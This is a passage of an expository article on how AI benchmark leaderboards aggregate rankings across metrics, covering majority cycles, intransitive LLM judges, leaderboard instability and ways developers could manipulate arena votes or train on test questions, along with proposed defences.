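Of the 83 groups, 78 have five models or fewer, while public leaderboards often list dozens. Among profiles with three metrics, the share that is single-peaked falls from 93 percent with three models to 59 percent with five and 23 percent with nine. In the paper's regression analysis, each additional model divides the odds of a single-peaked profile by roughly ten when the other factors stay the same. Closer agreement between the metrics raises the odds, and including time or length lowers them.

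The restrictions require strict rankings, so ties are another concern. The main analysis orders tied models alphabetically on every metric, so two metrics that both tie a pair of models rank the pair in the same order, which looks like agreement. Gordienko and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times with random tie-breaking. The share of single-peaked profiles barely changed, at 70.0 percent, and majorities were transitive in 93.5 percent of profiles. But the share of combinations that were single-peaked on all 57 subjects fell from 40.9 to 30.3 percent, and the share that were group-separable on all 57 fell from 34.7 to 24.7 percent. Claims that a restriction holds throughout a benchmark are therefore much more sensitive to ties than claims about the typical subject.

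The models date from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2, and there is little evidence from newer ones. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) ranks four models under 45 ways of scoring their answers to a test on financial text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats each of the others under a majority of them, and there are no cycles. However, a Condorcet winner can't be part of a cycle, so only the other three models could have formed one, and even 45 random rankings of three models produce a cycle only about 9 percent of the time.

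The 2025 arena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analysed give similarly limited evidence. Their ordinary maximal lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is possible only if none of the other 22 models beat it by majority. This doesn't show whether the other models form cycles.

### Results from other benchmarks

Gordienko and colleagues also tested two collections of datasets for classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. The PMLB results cover six classifiers on 63 datasets, scored by accuracy and by two measures of how well accuracy holds up on altered data. The OpenML results cover seven classifiers on 80 datasets, scored by accuracy, training time and prediction time.

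To judge these results, it helps to know how often three random rankings have a Condorcet winner. Let u, v and w be the chances that a randomly placed rival falls below x in each of the three rankings. The rival then loses to x by majority with probability

g = uv + uw + vw − 2uvw.

The probability that one of m alternatives beats all the others is m times the average of g^(m−1) over all values of u, v and w between 0 and 1. For three alternatives this is 17/18, which matches the one-in-18 chance of a cycle. It falls to 80 percent for six alternatives and 76 percent for seven.

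| | HELM MMLU (accuracy, time, length) | PMLB | OpenML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 4,731 | 63 | 80 |
| At least one restriction holds | 3,081 (65%) | 17 (27%) | 4 (5%) |
| Majority relation is transitive | 3,825 (81%) | 51 (81%) | 40 (50%) |
| Condorcet winner exists | 3,965 (84%) | 60 (95%) | 61 (76%) |
| Condorcet winner expected by chance | 89% | 80% | 76% |

PMLB has clearly more winners than expected by chance, which makes sense because all three of its metrics concern accuracy. OpenML has almost exactly the number expected by chance. Its 40 full rankings are harder to judge because the share expected from random rankings is 68 percent with five alternatives and 14 percent with nine. Still, a share of 50 percent with seven alternatives is probably somewhat above chance. On HELM MMLU, rankings by accuracy, time and length produce a winner slightly less often than random rankings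 would.

Majority voting also works on many profiles that don't meet the restrictions. On OpenML, none of the 80 datasets is single-peaked and only four are group-separable, but majority voting gives a full ranking on 36 others.

### A procedure for benchmark designers

Gordienko and colleagues turn their tests into a procedure that asks for less at each step:

1. Turn each metric's scores on each dataset into a ranking, and check whether the profile meets one of the restrictions. If it does on every dataset, use majority voting on each one and then combine the results.
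2. If no restriction holds, check directly whether the majority relation is transitive, and report the ranking if it is.
3. If there is no full ranking, look for a Condorcet winner.
4. If there is no winner, report the Smith set (the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it) along with the conflicting comparisons inside it. The application's priorities can then decide, for example by choosing the most accurate model in the group.

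On OpenML, the first two steps produce a ranking for 40 datasets, and the third identifies a winner for 21 more. The Smith set leaves out at least one classifier for 18 of the remaining 19 datasets and includes every classifier for the other one.

Organizers who want to rank only the systems already tested can start with the second step. If the number of metrics is odd, this step finds every ranking that the first step would.

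The datasets' majority rankings may disagree, so combining them is a separate problem even when each dataset has structure. Gordienko and colleagues use a method called commonality sharing. For each dataset's ranking, it counts how many datasets order each pair of models the other way and records the largest count. It then selects the ranking whose largest count is smallest. This method always gives a ranking, respects unanimity and treats the datasets alike. By Arrow's theorem, it must therefore violate independence if the datasets can rank three or more models in any order.

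The paper also recommends checking how stable the outcome is. For the 3,825 transitive HELM profiles with accuracy, time and length, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the original questions and recalculated all three metrics. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1 percent of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6 percent.

### One shared ability

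Metrics that all reward correct answers tend to agree, so researchers often use principal component analysis to study how far a single underlying ability explains the differences between models. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If it accounted for all the variation, and every test had a positive weight, all the tests would rank the models identically.

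Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first principal component explains 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second study used factor analysis. Unlike principal component analysis, a factor model estimates a separate error for each benchmark, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains.

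The highest figure comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), where one component explains 95 percent of the variation in a table of 23 cybersecurity tasks and ten models. But this figure may not measure how much the tasks agree on the ranking of the models. The analysis standardizes the columns, and if the columns are the models, the result shows that the same tasks are difficult for the different models. Tasks can differ greatly in difficulty and still rank the models in different orders.

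Even a dominant component leaves plenty of disagreement between rankings. If the scores on two tests have correlation r and follow a normal distribution, the probability that the tests order two random models the same way is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Krakauer's five tests have an average correlation of about 0.875, so two of them would rank about 84 percent of pairs of models in the same order and disagree on the rest, about one pair in six. The disagreements are concentrated among models of similar ability, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between.

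The component may also have become weaker. On four of the tests, Krakauer found that it explains 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64 percent from September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later period contains four models, too few for a firm conclusion. By then many models were also close to full marks on some of the tests, which leaves less variation that a shared ability could explain.

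### Agreement and trade-offs

A shared ability prevents majority cycles in a different way from single-peakedness. Suppose a model's score on each test is its ability plus an independent random error drawn from the same distribution for every model. Each test is then more likely than not to rank the abler of two models higher. With enough tests, the majority on every pair follows ability, much as in Condorcet's jury theorem, so the majority relation is a ranking. But a profile with that many tests will eventually meet none of the restrictions, because the errors can put the models in any order on an individual test. For example, once three tests each rank a different one of the same three models last, the profile isn't single-peaked along any line.

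Rankings can be single-peaked even when the metrics don't measure a shared ability. If models lie on a line from large, accurate and slow to small, inaccurate and fast, accuracy and speed may rank them in exactly opposite orders. A third metric may rank a model in the middle first, and the profile can still be single-peaked. Such conflicts are common in the HELM data, where accuracy, time and length each have a different best model in 760 of the 4,731 profiles. Only 256 of these 760, about a third, meet one of the restrictions.

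Gordienko and colleagues describe single-peakedness in rankings as a counterpart to the evidence that benchmark scores are nearly one-dimensional. The comparison has limits. A component with opposite weights for accuracy and speed can represent two reversed rankings, but a weighted sum can't represent a metric that ranks medium-sized models above both larger and smaller ones. More importantly, the studies of shared ability use tests that all reward correct answers. They give some reason to expect few cycles when organizers combine such tests, but no reason to expect few cycles when cost or speed also counts.

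Agreement is also weaker when language models act as raters. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares seven models' scores for several properties of texts. A single component explains 85 percent of the variation in the models' scores for sentiment, but an average of only 60 percent across all the properties. For some properties, that component mainly reflects a few of the models. The models may therefore rank the same texts quite differently, even when each model's scores produce a coherent ranking.

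### Judges whose own verdicts form cycles

A model that compares responses in pairs may not have a coherent ranking to contribute. The usual test is to count circular trios, in which the judge prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In every other trio, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with s wins does so in s(s − 1)/2 trios, so subtracting these from the total number of trios gives the number of circular ones. *Can LLMs Rank?* recommends reporting the result as the coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised:

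coefficient = 1 − (circular trios / largest possible number of circular trios).

A judge with no circular trios scores 1. A judge that flips a coin for each pair makes a quarter of all trios circular and scores close to 0 when there are many items.

In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared every pair among 80 texts, and 639 of the 82,160 trios (0.8 percent) were circular. The largest possible number is 21,320, so the coefficient is 0.97. Rates in other studies range from about the same to more than 20 percent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older OpenAI models on responses to general instructions, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* used summaries of 30 documents.

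| Source | Judge | Intransitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 1.4% |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |

The rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the judges against each other. Definitions of inconsistency vary too. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts a judge as inconsistent if it calls x and y equal, and y and z equal, but prefers x to z.

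Even when the rate of circular trios is low, many documents can contain one. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, each document has eight summaries, which form 56 trios, so a rate of 2 percent means about one circular trio per document on average. Between 33 and 67 percent of the documents had at least one, depending on the judge and the quality being assessed. Replacing simple win rates with a ranking method that reverses as few verdicts as possible did not consistently bring the rankings closer to those of human raters.

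Many of the contradictions seem to come from close comparisons. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's contradiction rate was 4.0 percent when the three models differed clearly in quality and 8.5 percent when they were similar. The order in which the two texts appear also contributes. When JEV gave its preferred text a probability below 50 percent, swapping the order changed the winner 37 percent of the time. When it gave a probability above 95 percent, swapping changed the winner in none of the 12,103 pairs.

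Errors of this kind should largely cancel out over many questions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare responses from 20 models, with each pair shown in both orders, and found no cycles among the models when they averaged its preferences over all the instructions. But some intransitive verdicts remained on individual instructions, even where the order of the responses made no difference, perhaps because a judge applies different criteria to different pairs.

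*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) develops a similar idea. It treats a model's choices as a mixture of several rankings, each coherent on its own, that can together form a cycle, as the rankings of Condorcet's voters do. If this is right, asking the same judge more times will not remove the cycle. Organizers would do better to ask about each criterion separately, although they would then have to combine the resulting rankings.

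A judge whose comparisons contain no cycles can still be unreliable. *Can LLMs Rank?* gives the example of a judge that picks a random ranking on each run and answers every comparison to match it. Its coefficient of consistency is always 1, but its rankings have nothing to do with the items. The paper therefore also measures how closely rankings from separate runs agree. It applies both measures to three models that set priorities for homelessness services and emergency care. Llama had the fewest circular trios, while Qwen gave the most similar rankings across runs.

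## How far leaderboards move when models or scales change

Rankings without much structure would do little harm if leaderboards barely moved when someone added a model or rescaled a test. Three failures can make two models swap places, and experiments often don't separate them. Arrow's independence fails if the two swap because the tests rank a third model differently, with no models added or removed. Stability under added alternatives fails if they swap because a new model joins the list. A leaderboard is sensitive to scale if they swap because one test's scores become more or less spread out, while every test still ranks all the models as before.

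Zhang and Hardt made the first systematic attempt to measure such effects, in the same 2024 paper as their version of Arrow's theorem. They tested sensitivity to scale on benchmarks that average scores, and stability on benchmarks that use win rates. They then compared the results with how much each benchmark's tasks disagree, which they call diversity. For n tasks and m models,

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

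S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all the tasks and the average total. Diversity is 0 if all the tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random.

Zhang and Hardt use diversity as a rough stand-in for universal domain, but it doesn't measure the structure that majority voting needs. On Formal Logic, each model's ranks add up to 6, so diversity is 1, and there is a majority cycle. On Human Aging, the totals are 5, 6 and 7, so diversity is still 0.89, but the profile is single-peaked.

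Sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that an "irrelevant" alteration can cause. Zhang and Hardt measure it both by the share of model pairs whose order reverses and by the furthest any one model moves, as a fraction of the leaderboard's length.

### Rescaling the tasks

For benchmarks that average scores, the alteration is label noise, which replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Every model's score then moves towards the level of guessing. If a is the share of answers left intact, a score s becomes a × s + (1 − a) × g, where g is the score for guessing. All gaps between models on that task shrink by the factor a, and the models keep their order. In Sen's framework, if scores aren't comparable between tasks, this change preserves all the information in them.

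Making some of a task's answers random can change which model has the higher average, even if the ranking on each task stays the same. Suppose model A scores 80 and 50 percent on two tasks and model B scores 60 and 65, so that A leads by 65 to 62.5 on average. If the first task has yes-or-no questions and half of its answers become random, A's score there falls to 65 and B's to 55. B then leads by 60 to 57.5 on average.

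Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would disturb each ranking most. They report these figures for three of the seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the table (about 85 places) |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% (about 62 places) |
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% (about 9 places) |

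Across benchmarks, diversity has a correlation of 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and 0.77 with the largest move. The charts behind these correlations also include constructed benchmarks, such as one task repeated 100 times and a set of random scores. Such extreme points can raise a correlation. The two measures can differ, as in the GLUE row, where few pairs reverse but one model moves across most of the leaderboard.

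These are worst cases. The search could leave 1 percent or less of a task's answers intact, which almost removes the task from the average. When at least 10 percent had to stay intact, the largest moves ranged from 18 to 71 percent of the table. When at least half had to stay intact, no task counted more than twice as much as another, but one model on OpenLLM could still move by 45 percent of the table.

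The link between diversity and sensitivity is partly a mathematical necessity. If all the tasks rank the models identically, every weighted average of their scores gives the same ranking, and no amount of label noise can change it. The result is also specific to averaging scores. Label noise leaves each task's ranking intact, so it doesn't affect mean win rate or majority voting.

### Adding models

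To test how stable win-rate benchmarks are when models are added, Zhang and Hardt took the top 20 percent of models and searched the other 80 percent for the group whose inclusion would reorder the top models most. Across eleven benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of reversed pairs and 0.50 with the largest move. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the table.

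These changes are less dramatic than they sound because the tables are short. Seven of the eleven benchmarks compare the same 26 image generators, so the top 20 percent is about five models, and half of that group is about two places. The search may also have missed larger changes. Again, someone has to pick the additions for their effect, so the results don't show how much a typical new release would change the order.

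Gordienko and colleagues, in *Beyond Arrow*, tested smaller changes on HELM's results for MMLU. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length, which is equivalent to Borda's count. When they added one more model, at least one pair of the original models changed places in 44 of the 57 subjects. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so most of the order may have stayed the same.

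In the High School World History example, Claude-3-Opus is third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth until Llama-2 is added. Llama-2 is less accurate than the 15 models already listed and finishes last overall, but it is faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude-3-Opus therefore drops a place in the speed ranking while GPT-3.5 doesn't, and the overall order of the three becomes Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, Claude-3-Opus. Someone choosing between Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5 would get different advice depending on whether the table included Llama-2, even though it finishes below both.

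Under this rule, adding a model raises another model's total of ranks by one for each metric on which the added model does better. Llama-2 is less accurate than both Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5, so adding it could change the difference between their totals by at most two, which means the totals must already have been close. The two GPT-4 models at the top kept their places.

Adding the newcomer has the same effect as keeping the list fixed and moving the newcomer from last place on every metric to its real ranks, as in the earlier nine-task example. Each of the 44 subjects therefore also contains a violation of Arrow's independence.

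Ordinary measurement error can also reorder a leaderboard. Gordienko and colleagues took the 3,825 HELM profiles for which majority voting gives a full ranking and checked whether any combination of small changes in response times could alter that ranking. If each time can change by up to 1 percent, 96 percent of the rankings stay the same under every combination. That share falls to 81 percent for changes of up to 5 percent and to 67 percent for changes of up to 10 percent.

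### Manipulating an arena

Worst-case changes in rank matter more when someone has a reason to cause them. Fleisig and colleagues used a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models to calculate how far each model could rise if someone cast votes strategically, entered copies of other models or chose prompts that suited it. They tested this only on the stored data, not on the live site.

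| Manipulation | Limit in the experiment | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes | 10,000 added votes | 20 places |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Chosen prompts | 10,000 added votes | 15 places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | Both limits | 45 places |

Adding copies of models can lift a model's rank because the Bradley–Terry method, like Borda's count, raises a model's score for beating opponents that its rivals lose to. Adding copies therefore tests whether a ranking is stable when alternatives are added. Most of the resulting rises were between one and seven places, with an average of 2.7, so the maximum of 15 is unusual.

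The other two manipulations, strategic voting and choosing prompts, test something else. Some strategic votes compare two of the target's rivals, and under a rule that met Arrow's independence condition, those votes wouldn't affect the target's order against either of them. Other strategic votes favour the target directly, and any sensible rule should respond to those. When prompts are chosen to help a model, every vote can still be honest. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the added prompts were in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Adding such prompts changes the mix of evaluators, and none of Arrow's conditions forbids a rule to respond to that change.

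Fleisig and colleagues also ran a test without copies or false votes, leaving out one real family of models at a time and checking whether the remaining models kept their order. Removing the family with the most influence on a given model typically moved that model one to four places. Removing a family also removes many votes, so they compared this with removing the same number of votes at random. The random removals accounted for some of the movement but not all. For 38 percent of models, the presence or absence of a single other model had a larger effect than any of the random removals. This test is probably the best available guide to how unstable such a leaderboard is in ordinary use, though it still uses the most influential family for each model.

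Models many places apart on a leaderboard may differ only slightly in performance. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* reports that the first-ranked model on the same platform beat the twentieth in only 58 percent of comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a tight cluster were among the easiest to move in the rankings. A large number of votes offers some protection against manipulation, because the number of manipulated votes needed to move a model grows roughly in proportion to the total. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes.

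### Instability and luck

Entering copies of a model can help its developer even if the ranking rule has no flaw. *Strategic Candidacy* assumes that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so copies would make no difference with unlimited votes. With limited votes, each copy gets its own random results, and the developer benefits from whichever copy is luckiest. The paper calls this the lottery-ticket effect. A copy also gives every other model a new opponent, but this changes any model's chance of winning only slightly, by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair.

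The paper's remedy is to ask developers to rank their own models. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. Submitting a second copy of a model then doesn't improve the developer's chance of winning, because a lucky result counts only for the copy the developer ranked higher, and that copy could have been just as lucky alone. If developers rank their models truthfully, the method also makes the whole leaderboard more accurate.

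*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines how luck affects benchmark rankings. Sorting models by noisy scores puts lucky ones near the top, so the leaders' scores tend to be too high. The paper proposes publishing corrected scores, an interval of plausible ranks for each model, and tiers of models. The method assumes a fixed pool of models, so it can show that third and fifth place are too close to separate, but not that adding another model would swap them. Asking more questions would narrow the intervals, but a win rate would still depend just as much on which models are in the pool.

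Fleisig and colleagues propose a different defence for each manipulation. To counter strategic votes, platforms can verify voters, look for people whose votes always help the same model, and stop users from viewing many comparisons without voting. Against chosen prompts, they can sort prompts into groups, such as languages, and give each group equal weight. Against copies, they can limit similar entries or give more weight to wins by highly placed models. Nauru's elections use a similar variant of Borda's count, in which first place earns one point, second place a half and third place a third. In the experiment, this weighting cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

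### Training on the test

Developers can also raise a model's own scores by choosing its prompt, which the text-embedding leaderboard lets them do. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reports that one model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompt and the others used default prompts. Any of the models could rank first if it used its best prompt and its rivals used their worst.

A more serious method is to include the test questions in a model's training data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues treat this as a form of bribery, in which each task is a voter that the developer can bribe to rank a model first. They calculate the fewest tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model at the top, assuming that training on a task always produces a perfect score. The table shows the median of this number across all the models on each benchmark.

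| Rule | MMLU (57 tasks, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

When a leaderboard ranks models by average score, the best strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. A model that trails the leader by an average of 10 points across 57 subjects needs 570 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 50 percent on its weakest subjects, perfect scores on 12 of them would be enough.

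Under majority voting, a model that comes first on half of the tasks at least ties with every rival, so no model needs to come first on more than 29 of the 57 MMLU subjects or 12 of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The typical model needs exactly that many. Mean win rate has no such limit, because a strong rival also earns points by beating the other models on the remaining tasks.

The medians include many weak models, whose developers would have little hope of passing them off as the best. Models near the top need far less training to reach first place. If MMLU ranked models by their average score, three of the 22 (14 percent), including the current leader, could be first after training on five subjects or fewer. Under majority voting or win rates, only the current leader (5 percent) could.

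Finding the smallest set of tasks is computationally hard in general under Borda's count and mean win rate, but this gives little protection in practice, since standard software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks. Assuming perfect scores favours the developer, because leaked questions may improve a model only partly and can make it worse at other tasks. The assumption probably also exaggerates how easily the average can be manipulated, because the average rises with every extra point, while a win rate stops rising once the model is first on a task.

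In this experiment the trained model's own results change, and a rule should respond to that, so the experiment doesn't test independence, stability or scale. But it complicates the choice between rules, because mean win rate, the hardest rule to rig here, is also the one that depends on which other models are on the list.

### Fixing the scale or the comparison set

Organizers can avoid much of this movement by giving each model a score that doesn't depend on its competitors, so that a new entry can't change the order of older ones. In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) explain that they replaced HELM's mean win rate with the average score because win rates depend on which models are compared and because tiny differences in scores can reverse ranks.

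Somebody has to choose how to scale the scores. One of the five tests in HELM Capabilities, WildBench, uses AI models to score conversations from 1 to 10, while the others report a share between 0 and 1. The organizers convert WildBench's scores to the same range, since its gaps would otherwise count nine times as much. The conversion is sensible, but it doesn't show that going from 5 to 6 on WildBench is worth as much as 11 percentage points on a mathematics test. Adjusting for guessing also changes how much each test counts. If organizers rescale a multiple-choice test so that guessing earns zero, its gaps grow by a third when there are four options per question but only by a ninth when there are ten.

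Such choices can decide first place. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first edition with an average of 0.679, against 0.674 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its lead came mainly from olympiad mathematics, while Claude did best on the tests of general knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Giving mathematics less weight could have reversed their order.

The alternative is to keep win rates but calculate them against a fixed set of reference models, as *JP-TL-Bench* does. How much an improvement raises a model's win rate then depends on how the reference models' scores are spaced. Suppose three reference models score 60, 61 and 62 on one task and 20, 50 and 80 on another. A model that improves from 59 to 63 on the first task goes from beating none of them to beating all three. The same improvement on the second task doesn't change its win rate, because it beats the same two models before and after. Fixing the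 comparison set therefore stops new models from changing existing win rates, but the results still depend on which older models are in the set. Once every new model beats all the reference models, the new models have identical win rates and the leaderboard can't be used to rank them.

Majority voting between pairs avoids both problems, at the cost of possible cycles and of ignoring the size of every gap.

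Organizers can also try to reduce the disagreement between rankings that makes the choice of rule matter. Some of it may come from uneven preparation rather than real differences in ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked models much more alike after every model had the same kind of practice on the task. If this holds for other tests, averages and win rates should also become more stable, since both change less when tasks agree. Practice will not, however, make accuracy and speed rank models in the same order.
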